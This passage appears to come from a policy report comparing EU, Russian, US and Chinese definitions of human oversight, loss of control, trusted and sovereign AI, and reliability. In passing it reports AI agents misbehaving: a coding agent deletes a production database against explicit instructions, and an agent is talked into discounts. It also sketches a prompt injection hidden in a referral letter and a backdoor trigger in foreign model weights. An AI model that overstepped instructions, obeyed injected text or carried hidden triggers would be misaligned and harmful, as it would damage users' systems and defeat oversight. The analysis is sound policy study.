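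An older theoretical objection to human oversight comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine's work. An overseer can't redo 1,000 risk calculations in her head, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and she will miss a wrong answer that looks plausible.

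Defenders of oversight reply that we can learn from these failures how to do it properly. EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: the overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The overseer in Lyon already has a way to intervene. Her bank could give her enough information by showing a confidence level for each score, and more freedom to override by promising that nobody will punish her for an override that turns out badly. Ensuring that her intentions fit the role is much harder. Training can teach her to recognise bias, but in the Commission's experiments people tended to favour their employer's interests even when nobody had told them what those interests were.

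Another reply is that critics expect too much of one safeguard. Article 14 is particularly concerned with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy in Article 15. On this view, the overseer is a second safeguard, and the provider has to build good software whether or not the overseer catches its mistakes. This seems right as a reading of the law, but the provider or the bank may still test less thoroughly because it trusts the overseer to catch what it missed, a danger the EDPS also raises.

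It may be better to have the overseer check fewer applications. In the time she now spends on 1,000, she could study 30 for nearly four and a half minutes each. If 5% of all recommendations were wrong, there would be about a 79% chance that her 30 included at least one of them, and she would have time to recognise it. Over several weeks she could spot the pattern in the poor district. The other 970 applicants would get no human check, though the eight seconds each gets now may not be enough for a meaningful one. The draft European standard leaves room for this sort of retrospective review.

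AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, make the problem worse. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pushed for them. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Few of the individual discounts would have alarmed an overseer, and having a person approve every sale would have defeated the purpose of using an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to run unattended.

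### What counts as losing control

The EU has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which many agents run. The July 2025 Code of Practice helps companies comply with them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include a mismatch with human intentions or values, deception, and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

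The word "reliably" makes this definition demanding. A model that obeys nine stop commands out of ten can accept and execute instructions, so it is arguably still controllable under TS 8200, but nobody can reliably shut it down. The definition doesn't specify which humans must have this control. In practice, it must mainly be the developer, because a bank that rents a model can stop using it but usually can't modify it.

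Signatories must adopt a safety framework, implement it, keep it up to date and notify the Commission's AI Office of it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and the same site's text of the commitments. They must always assess the risk of loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, CSET explains, they must add safeguards and reassess it until it is acceptable. Each company drafts its own criteria for "acceptable", so the effect of this requirement depends heavily on how closely the AI Office reads them.

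A company that doesn't sign the Code can show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signing gives a company less legal assurance than following a harmonised standard would, because the Code carries no presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for these models by October 2026.

American lawmakers also use the phrase "loss of control", but they do not agree on its meaning. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, compared American and European definitions and found no consensus. California's law SB 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is. The bill defines the term through a long list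 of alternatives, including a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers even minor errors, such as a chatbot exceeding a requested length.

One real incident separates the definitions. A coding system deleted a company's entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues argue that the EU Code's definition could cover this, while that of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that many governments support, would not. The same reasoning extends to the Senate bill and to a definition from the research institute RAND:

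| Source of the definition | Deciding words | Is the deleted database a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "reliably direct" | Arguably yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "contrary to its instruction" | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | "no clear path to regaining control" | No |
| RAND | "potentially catastrophic consequences" | Probably not |

The disagreement would affect incident counts. For the same systems in the same year, a European official using the Code's wording could report dozens of cases while a colleague using the International AI Safety Report's wording found none. Usage in older industries offers little help in settling the definition. In US defence documents alone, Stix and colleagues found "loss of control" used for enemy takeover of a weapon, theft of information and mishaps in air combat.

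Their solution is to grade the events. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of losing control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. *Deviation* covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US national risk assessment, and would include the deleted database. *Bounded* loss of control is worse and is hard, but still possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control means human extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, suggests that policymakers need not read "loss of control" as covering every small failure or only extinction.

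The grades are useful for sorting events by size but less useful for judging how controllable they are. The scale is meant to measure both an event's severity and how hard it is to interrupt, but for lack of better data, Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both. A $2 billion accident that an operator ends within an hour would therefore rank the same as one that nobody knows how to stop, although the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report differ over that distinction.

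## Trusted and sovereign AI: the Russian terms

Russian engineers call controllability управляемость (*upravlyaemost*), but Russian officials seldom make it the main subject of a document. They write much more about доверие (*doverie*, "trust") and доверенный (*doverenny*) AI, usually translated as "trusted AI". An engineer can test a machine's controllability by giving it an order, but trust is an attitude towards the machine, so anyone who defines it has to decide whose attitude counts.

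Доверенный is a past participle and implies that somebody has already granted the trust, whereas an English speaker can call a system trustworthy even if nobody has ever relied on it. A related noun, доверенность, means a power of attorney. In Russian computer security, the adjective often marks official acceptance. Under a government decree of November 2023, owners of critical infrastructure must move to доверенные combinations of hardware and software by 2030. One condition for qualifying as доверенный is being listed in the state's register of Russian electronics.

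English versions can blur this distinction. *Trusted artificial intelligence* (Avdoshin and Pesotskaya, 2022) has доверенный in its Russian title and "trusted" in its English title, but its English abstract uses "reliable".

### Trust and control in the GOST standards

Rosstandart's main text on ways to ensure trust in AI systems is the standard GOST R 59276-2020. It defines trust as the confidence of the consumer, and where necessary of regulators and other interested parties, that a system can perform its tasks with the required quality.

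Suppose an electricity company in Novosibirsk buys software that predicts which transformers are about to fail. The contract requires the software to find 90 of every 100 failing transformers, and it finds 95. The company has good grounds to trust the software even if nobody can halt it, unless the contract also requires a stop function. Trust in this sense includes controllability only when somebody requires it. The words "where necessary" also don't specify who decides whether the regulator must be confident as well as the company.

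Reliability is one part of quality, and the usual Russian word for it, надёжность (*nadyozhnost*), is broader than the English. GOST 27.002, a general engineering standard, translates надёжность as "dependability", which also covers durability and ease of repair. It reserves безотказность, literally "freedom from failure", for "reliability". Writers on AI nevertheless use надёжность for reliability. In a document that deals with attacks on AI models, the central bank, Банк России, takes надёжность, "AI system", "explainability" and "predictability" from GOST R 71476-2024, and "AI" and "AI model" from the national strategy. It does not take a term for controllability from either source.

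GOST R 71476-2024 is the Russian version of the ISO/IEC vocabulary and came into force in January 2025. Rosstandart's catalogue entry for it, *Искусственный интеллект. Концепции и терминология искусственного интеллекта* (2024), puts the ISO/IEC number in brackets, which by Russian convention means that the text has been modified (an identical text would have a slash before the number). An evaluator who finds a familiar term in a Russian contract should therefore compare the Russian and ISO/IEC definitions before assuming they match.

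Russia has a separate standard on controllability, PNST 837-2023, titled *Искусственный интеллект. Управляемость автоматизированных систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Artificial intelligence. Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems"). Its 32 pages cover the same topics as TS 8200, the international framework on controllability. Russian standards therefore include the ISO sense of controllability, under the name управляемость.

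The Russian standard is only preliminary, however. "PNST" stands for "preliminary national standard", which Rosstandart issues for a trial period, and this one expires on 1 January 2027. Rosstandart approved it in November 2023, five months before ISO and IEC published TS 8200, so the translators worked from a committee draft. SC 42 changed its description of the purpose of control during drafting, so the Russian text may lack the published sentence about not presupposing who is in charge.

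The translators also had to choose between the two Russian words for control, and the catalogue's summary uses both. It renders TS 8200's transfer of control as a transfer of управление (steering) *or* контроль (checking). If the control room in Novosibirsk hands a technician only контроль of the prediction software, she may be able to watch it but not change anything, in which case she wouldn't be in control under TS 8200.

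### The national strategy and the ethics code

The national AI strategy contains the more politically important definition of trust. President Putin approved the strategy in the decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019) and amended it in February 2024. The amended text defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet security standards and whose developers took account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. The definition also requires that their use cannot harm people, violate their basic rights or damage the interests of society and the state.

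The strategy's test doesn't depend on the consumer's confidence, which is central to GOST R 59276. The Novosibirsk company could be happy with software that fails the test, for example because it sends a map of the grid's weak points to a server abroad. The state has its own interest in the matter, even if the company doesn't mind or never finds out.

No engineer can promise to *exclude* the possibility of harm, and the strategy's own principle of security is less demanding. It forbids using AI to harm people or organisations deliberately, and calls for other risks to be prevented or minimised. The president's amendment also defines trusted AI partly by whether it meets security standards. But in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект*, an article submitted two weeks before the amendment, Avetisyan (2024) wrote that attempts to set standards for developing trusted AI had not yet succeeded. He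 directs the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), the country's best-known centre for this research.

Another principle in the strategy is technological sovereignty, meaning a necessary level of Russian independence in AI, achieved partly by favoring domestic technology. This resembles China's 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), but the strategy does not use a word for control to express the idea. It also treats trust and sovereignty separately.

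The best Russian source on human control of AI is the AI ethics code that a group of large companies launched in October 2021. The code is voluntary and covers only civilian AI, so it has no bearing on Russia's position in talks on autonomous weapons. Under the code, signatories should provide human oversight of any AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. A person should be able to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions at any stage, where reasonably applicable. People remain responsible for all the consequences, and signatories shouldn't leave moral choices to a machine.

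Under the code, if the Novosibirsk software could cut off power to a district, a company engineer should be able to cancel that decision. This is close to the override in the EU AI Act, but the code lacks the Act's requirements for training and authority. In a passage on self-improving systems, the code also calls for state control over the use of "strong" AI, meaning AI with general abilities.

### How "trusted" dropped out of the law

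In 2026 "trusted" nearly became a category in Russian law. *Закон об ИИ в России*, by the law firm BGP Litigation (2026), explains that the first draft of the AI bill, published on 18 March, covered AI from development to introduction and use. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, the draft included a class of trusted models whose security federal bodies would have verified. These bodies oversee information protection and technical intelligence, so "trusted" here meant trusted by the security services.

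A revised draft in May still had three categories (sovereign, national and trusted), according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Businesses had objected to parts of the bill. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the presidential council on civil legislation had too. The bill reached the lower house on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*, and became law within five weeks. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* explains that by then the focus had narrowed from the whole AI market to large foundation models, which are programs with at least a billion parameters that can serve as the basis for other software.

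The law, No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, has two categories, sovereign and national. Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out that these are not the only possible ones, so the trusted category could return. For now, the rules are at very different stages:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Trusted" as a category of model | In the drafts of March and May only |
| General provisions of Law 243-FZ | In force since 1 September 2026 |
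| Duties of developers of sovereign and national models | Enacted, apply from 1 March 2027 |
| Procedure for examining models and granting status | Draft, planned for 1 March 2027 |
| List of uses reserved for sovereign and national models | Left to the government |
| Penalties | None introduced by August 2026 |

The last row comes from the law firm sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), which describes liability under the law as certain in principle but not yet backed by specific measures.

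### What makes a model sovereign or national

Both kinds of model must come from a Russian company, defined here as one whose capital is at least half Russian-owned. User queries and stored data must stay in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A sovereign model is entirely Russian. A national model may contain foreign open-source components, but a Russian developer must determine its essential characteristics, according to the deputy prime minister's office in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ* (2026).

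The Novosibirsk company, which now wants a language model to read its engineers' fault reports, has three offers. One Russian firm has trained a model from scratch, which could get sovereign status. Another has retrained a Chinese open model, which could get national status. The third offer is an American model, rented over the internet, that can't get either status, though the law doesn't ban it.

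The company may accept any of the three until the government reserves its kind of work for Russian models, and officials have named critical infrastructure as a priority. Models already in use on 1 March 2027 would then be exempt until 1 September 2032, but only if the data stay in Russia. The exemption would help a company that ran a downloaded foreign model on its own servers, but not one that sent its fault reports to California.

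In November the digital ministry published draft by-laws that define a "national" model in more detail. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) reports that the developer must independently control the model's essential characteristics and be able to retrain it freely, including by changing its functions. CNews's *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) reports that national models must also be trained in Russia. For a model built on foreign weights, this presumably means further training.

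This kind of control is meant to protect against a supplier, much as in China's 2018 procurement standard. But the Chinese standard gives the user control of its product, whereas the Russian draft gives the developer control of the model. The Novosibirsk company could buy a national model and still depend completely on the Russian firm that retrained it. Even if that firm tripled its prices, the model would still count as national.

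The criteria do not mention the chips in the data centre either, although Chinese officials put chips near the top of their list. A model could run in Russia on American chips and still meet the published conditions on location and ownership. It is less clear how "entirely Russian" applies to the software frameworks used in training, since the most popular ones are American.

### Who grants the status

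Under the draft by-laws, ISP RAS would first examine a model against Russian law and "cultural context". TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the federal budget would pay for this work, and developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to the model's programming interface. The ministry describes the institute as an independent laboratory, but it would hardly be independent of the state, which would fund the work, even if it were independent of the developers.

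After receiving a favourable opinion, the developer applies to the ministry. The ministry checks the documents and sends them to the security bodies for approval, and a government commission on digital development makes the final decision. Successful models go into a register, which the ministry intends to open to the public. Sostav's account does not include the grounds on which the security bodies might refuse a model.

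BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) described the examination in August as voluntary, with state support and access to public procurement as the reward. That is fair for a company that sells chatbots to teenagers, but a company whose customers run power stations has less choice, because a model without the status can't be sold for that use once the government reserves it.

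Access through a programming interface suits an examination of a model's answers, but it is a much weaker way to check for hidden behaviour, which matters for a national model built on foreign weights. Suppose someone abroad trained the original model to give false safety advice whenever a prompt contains a particular sequence of three words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, such sequences. An examiner testing a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. Luck or a clever method could shorten the search, and the security bodies may have other ways to look, but ordinary questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. Retraining in Russia might or might not remove the hidden behaviour.

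### What trusted-AI researchers test

Researchers at ISP RAS use "trusted" in a narrower, more technical sense than the strategy does. *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the new threats that the spread of AI has brought. Researchers in this field look for ways an attacker or a hidden fault could make a model behave incorrectly. One is a poisoned dataset, which the central bank's document defines as data deliberately altered to make a model trained on them malfunction.

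Another is a small change to the input. The Russian standard on the robustness of neural networks, *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей. Часть 1. Обзор* (2022), is an edition of an ISO/IEC report, and its bibliography includes the paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that explained why such changes work. Their explanation is easiest to follow for a simple model that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

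score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

An attacker who may change each input by at most ε gets the largest fall in the score by lowering every input that has a positive weight and raising every input that has a negative one. The score then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|)

Suppose the Novosibirsk software checks transformers using heat images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and reports a fault when the score is above zero. Each pixel has a weight, and the average size of the weights is 0.05, so their sizes add up to 500. A dangerously hot transformer scores 4. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, too little for a person to notice, the score falls by 5 to −1 and the software reports no fault. The fall is this large because the tiny changes add up over many pixels. With only 100 pixels and the same average weight, it would have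 been 0.05.

The same arithmetic proves that no attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.008 can hide this fault, since 4 divided by 500 is 0.008. Such proofs are far harder for a large neural network, so testers often try known attacks and count how many succeed. These tests can show that a model is weak, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the testers didn't try.

ISP RAS also examines the tools engineers use to build models, and has released checked versions of two American frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. The institute keeps the foreign code and looks for flaws in it, whereas under the sovereign category the law rewards a developer for having no foreign components. For the electricity company, the inspected foreign framework could well be safer than an uninspected Russian one.

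None of these tests shows whether an engineer can switch the transformer software off.

### Who does the controlling?

Although "controllability" is rare in Russian policy, the verb контролировать ("to control" or "to check") is not, and the texts differ on who controls what. The central bank warns about outside sources, such as websites, that an attacker may control. In the draft by-laws, the Russian developer controls the essential characteristics of a national model. Putin told a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026 that Russia itself must control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, as Prime reports in *Россия должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей* (2026).

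His sentence could mean that state inspectors should check a model's behaviour before approving it, which is контроль in the usual Russian sense, or that officials should steer the model by telling its developer how it should answer. Vesti, in *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети* (2026), paraphrased the passage as a call for Russia to set its own *standards* of safety, quality and behaviour, which is somewhere between the two readings.

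The purpose of training models on domestic values is clearer than the method. Putin argued that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of users. He linked domestic training to the sovereignty of "our thinking" as well as to technological independence, according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026). The danger he describes is foreign influence on users' thinking, rather than a machine that ignores commands or a supplier who cuts off service. A foreign model could stop when told to, run on a server in Russia and still be the kind of model he was warning about.

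| Text | Who controls or grants trust | Over what | Against what | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNST 837-2023 | Probably any authorised agent | The system's state | Left open | To make intervention possible |
| GOST R 59276-2020 | The consumer, with regulators where necessary | The quality of the system's work | Poor performance | Confidence in use |
| Ethics code (2021) | A person; the state for "strong" AI | Significant decisions | Harmful decisions | Human responsibility |
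| National strategy (as amended in 2024) | Left open | AI technologies and their use | Harm to people, society or the state; foreign dependence | Security and sovereignty |
| Law 243-FZ and draft by-laws | The Russian developer and the state commission | The model's characteristics, data and answers | Foreign suppliers and foreign values | Independence and compliance |

Only the first row matches the ISO sense of controllability, though the override in the ethics code comes close. The technical conditions for sovereign and national status mostly concern independence from foreign suppliers. The values requirement and the security bodies' approval concern the state, though a developer who wants public contracts has a commercial reason to accept both.

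This does not show that Russian engineers care less than others about stopping a machine, because a power company may have detailed shutdown rules for all its equipment, including AI, and never publish them. There is even less evidence about the new statuses. No model can receive either one under the planned procedure before March 2027, so nobody outside the ministry can yet tell how many models the examiners will reject. The government also has yet to decide which uses to reserve, and until it does, a Russian hospital or power station can lawfully run a model without trusted status.

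## Reliability: performing as required, and who sets the requirement

"Reliable" appears in Chinese speeches, American defence policy and Russian standards. Engineers in all three countries use it in roughly the same sense, to describe a machine that keeps doing its job. They differ over what the job includes, and their definitions rarely specify who decides.

### Five versions

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk framework, uses the definition of reliability from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC 22989, an AI vocabulary, has a shorter definition. The US Department of Defense's version is in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. A Chinese version appears in *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua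 University. The nearest EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Article 15*, the part of the AI Act on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

| Text | What it asks of the system | For how long | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, from TS 5723 | To "perform as required, without failure" under given conditions | A given interval, up to the system's whole life | Belong to a separate trait, "secure and resilient" |
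| ISO/IEC 22989 | "Consistent intended behaviour and results" | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Department of Defense | "Explicit, well-defined uses", with tests of safety, security and effectiveness within them | Entire life cycle | Included, through the security tests |
| CISS | To operate in line with its intended goals and achieve desired outcomes | Not stated | Included, along with a fallback for severe problems |
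| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Entire life cycle | Included, under cybersecurity |

These differences affect what counts as a reliability failure. Suppose a patient hides an instruction in her referral letter telling the AI receptionist in Chengdu to put her first in the queue, and the receptionist obeys. If this happens often, the receptionist is unreliable by CISS's definition. NIST would class it as a security problem, so a tester using NIST's terms could still report perfect reliability.

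CISS treats a fallback, such as a nurse who takes over the queue, as part of reliability. Under Article 15, a fallback is one possible way to achieve robustness. NIST's definition doesn't mention fallbacks, since a system that never fails doesn't need one.

ISO and IEC aren't entirely consistent either. According to *reliability* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, the phrase "consistent intended behaviour and results" comes from an information security standard. ISO/IEC 22989 adds in a later clause that a reliable AI system gives the required predictions and decisions "consistently correctly", which makes accuracy part of reliability. But ISO/IEC's proposal for a new standard on measuring reliability, *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), excludes the question of whether an output is correct, fair, safe,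 secure, ethical or robust.

Reliability is different from accuracy, robustness, safety and trustworthiness. A hospital tool that turns doctors' speech into notes is accurate but unreliable if it gets 99% of words right but crashes during every fifth recording. If it works every day in a quiet office but fails in a noisy ward, it is reliable under office conditions but not robust. If it correctly writes down a tenfold overdose that a doctor mistakenly dictated, it is reliable but unsafe, because it puts a patient in danger. If it never fails but its maker sells the recordings to an insurer, it is reliable but not trustworthy. NIST calls validity and reliability the base of trustworthiness, which also includes privacy and fairness.

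### Failures per hour

Reliability means much the same thing across fields and languages because engineers were counting failures long before they built AI. In classical reliability engineering, it is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Railway engineers use a similar definition, which the EU's rail agency, ERA, reproduces from an international rail standard. It lets them count kilometres, running hours or cycles instead of calendar time. Russian engineers call the same idea безотказность, "freedom from failure".

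The ISO/IEC proposal lists policy documents from the EU and eight countries, including the United States, China and India, that call for reliable AI. A comparison of US and Chinese documents also found strong overlap on the term. Laboratories in China and the United States can compare failure counts if they agree on what a failure is.

The simplest way to turn a count into a forecast is to assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate, λ (lambda). In a short time Δt the system fails with a probability of about λΔt, so it survives with a probability of about 1 − λΔt. Multiplying the survival probabilities of all the short intervals up to time t gives the survival function:

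R(t) = exp(−λt)

R(t) is the probability that the system runs until time t without failing. If the hospital's medicine robot fails once every 500 hours on average, its failure rate λ is 0.002 per hour. Its chance of running for a day without failing is exp(−0.048), or 95%, and for a week it is 71%. Its chance of lasting 500 hours, the average time between failures, is only 37%, because a few very long runs pull the average up.

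An outline for the planned standard, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2024), describes a rule engine in a banking product that had been extensively tested. A later measurement put its chance of running for one hour without failure at one in a hundred million, which at a constant rate means about 18 failures an hour. The developers then aimed for an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure, or about one failure every six days, and found 45 more potential failures that they had to fix. The earlier tests had evidently not shown how reliable the engine would be in continuous use.

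### After an update

If a robot's failure rate is constant, then after 400 hours of running it is as likely to get through tomorrow without failing as a new one. Software may also have a roughly constant failure rate as long as the program and the mix of requests stay the same. Software doesn't wear out, as the software architecture site arc42 notes, and its failures come from faults in its requirements, design or code, or from changes around it.

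However, companies update language models often, and an update can change the failure rate. The ISO/IEC outline describes a company that rents a model over the internet and always uses the newest version. Newer versions have performed better, but some updates have changed the format of the model's answers, so the company's own system fails until somebody rewrites the prompts. The updates come at unpredictable times.

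Suppose such a system fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour for its first 100 hours, and an update then raises the rate to 0.02 for the next 100. An engineer who projected the original rate would expect an exp(−0.2), or 82%, chance of the system running all 200 hours without failure. Adding up the changing rate over time gives the actual chance, which is exp(−(0.1 + 2)), or 12%.

Statisticians have more flexible models for failure rates that change over time, but they must choose among them. The outline cites a study of self-driving cars from four companies, which counted a failure whenever the car gave a warning or the test driver had to take over. One statistical model suited Waymo and Cruise, another suited Pony AI, and a third suited Zoox. Since four fleets with much the same task needed three statistical models, one is unlikely to suit every language model. The drafters think ordinary statistics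 can at least estimate how often an update breaks something. That seems right for a customer who has been through 40 updates, but two updates seem too few for an estimate. ISO/IEC still listed the standard as a working draft in May 2026.

Users gradually learn when to trust a system, and an update can also make that knowledge obsolete without their noticing, as *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes. For example, a radiologist who knows that her software misses small fractures may keep double-checking for them after an update, when the new version misses something else.

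Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that smaller updates can also change how users should interpret the output. They propose telling users only about changes that exceed set thresholds, since a notice about every change would overwhelm them.

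American defence policy has made frequent updates a goal. In a memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered officials to arrange for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion in buying them. This deadline is hard to reconcile with the 2020 principle of testing AI across its entire life cycle. If one copy of a model runs for 30 days, or 720 hours, without failing, and the failure rate is assumed to be constant, the test rules out with 95% confidence only rates above about one failure in 240 hours. Running a hundred copies in parallel without a failure would rule out rates above about one in 24,000 hours, provided the test conditions resemble real use. The department could also start testing earlier if a developer gave it the model before release.

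### Five runs per task

Most tests of AI agents report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times per model. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time.

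Their measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. They average this over all the tasks. With five runs, a task can have only three scores:

| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Suppose two airlines use agents that each complete 60% of requests. The first airline's agent always handles refunds and seat changes correctly but always fails on lost luggage, so it scores 1. The second airline's agent succeeds in three runs out of five on every kind of request, so it scores 0.04. The first airline can send luggage problems to its staff, but the second doesn't know which requests to send.

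Repeated trials can also make a system look more reliable than it is, depending on what the tester counts. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task in each independent run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. A software engineer who can discard bad attempts may care about the chance of at least one success, but a passenger who asks for a refund once needs an agent that succeeds every time.

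Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. On the general-assistant tasks, reliability barely improved. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the testers reworded the instructions. Newer models were better at estimating their own chances of success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

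These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have stronger successors, and the study included no Chinese or Russian models. The testers turned off deliberate randomness in the models where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these.

The study doesn't estimate a classical failure rate because, Rabanser and colleagues argue, three of the requirements are missing for agents: an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. For instance, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear whether the agent failed. The researchers report safety separately from the overall score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They recommend repeating the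 tests at regular intervals to account for updates, but their own experiment compares different models and doesn't follow one deployed agent through its updates.

### Ninety-seven refusals

Measuring a model's reliability requires a rule for what counts as a failure. Suppose a tester asks a model the same politically sensitive question 100 times, and it refuses 97 times and answers three times, once incorrectly. Based on the same transcripts, the model is 97% reliable if it is required to refuse, 3% reliable if it is required to answer, and 2% reliable if it is required to answer correctly.

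The consistency formula gives the same score whether refusing or answering counts as success. With p at 0.97 the score is 0.94², or 0.88, and with p at 0.03 it is (−0.94)², also 0.88. Two governments that disagree about which response counts as success could therefore agree that the model is consistent, even though one would approve it and the other would reject it.

The definitions don't settle which government is right because they leave open whose requirements a system should meet. "As required" in TS 5723, "intended" in ISO/IEC 22989 and CISS's "desired outcomes" all depend on what some person or body, the system's principal, wants from it. The principal could be the user who asked the question, the company that built the model, the business that deployed it or a regulator.

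Governments have begun to set these requirements. Chinese regulators expect AI services to keep prohibited political content out of their answers, so they may consider a refusal reliable behavior. In its January memorandum, the US Department of War ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses" and ordered benchmarks for objectivity. It also wants models without usage policies that could limit lawful military uses, so it could consider a refusal a failure even if the developer intended it.

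Article 15 leaves the provider much of the choice about how accurate a system must be. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't put a number on it. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Work on a separate European accuracy standard is at an early stage, since DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project.

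Even a good standard may not be able to define what the system is required to do. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that distributes scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is clearly correct, so nobody can calculate accuracy without first deciding how much each of these matters. They add that the Act's demand for consistent performance doesn't help, because testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity duties as resilience against disruptions of performance, which also leaves open what the system should do.

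The requirement can be wrong even when no politics is involved. Other researchers found errors, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks originally in the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. An agent that solved one of these tasks correctly and was sure of its answer could be scored as both mistaken and overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all the agents looked more accurate and better at judging their own work on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

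## Alignment: with users, with human values or with the state

A system that always meets its requirement can still do harm if the requirement is wrong. Alignment researchers therefore ask whether what an AI system does or pursues fits what its principal intends or values. In most research papers the principal is a user, an operator or humanity as a whole, but in official tests of AI models it is often a state.

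### Whose wishes, and which ones

In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), the American researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment narrowly, as an AI trying to do what its operator wants. Researchers call this intent alignment. A travel assistant that books a flight to San José in California for a customer who meant San José in Costa Rica is aligned in this sense if it misunderstood her, but not if it knew which city she meant and chose California for the commission. The definition sets no moral standard for the operator, so a chatbot that faithfully helps a censor is aligned with the censor.

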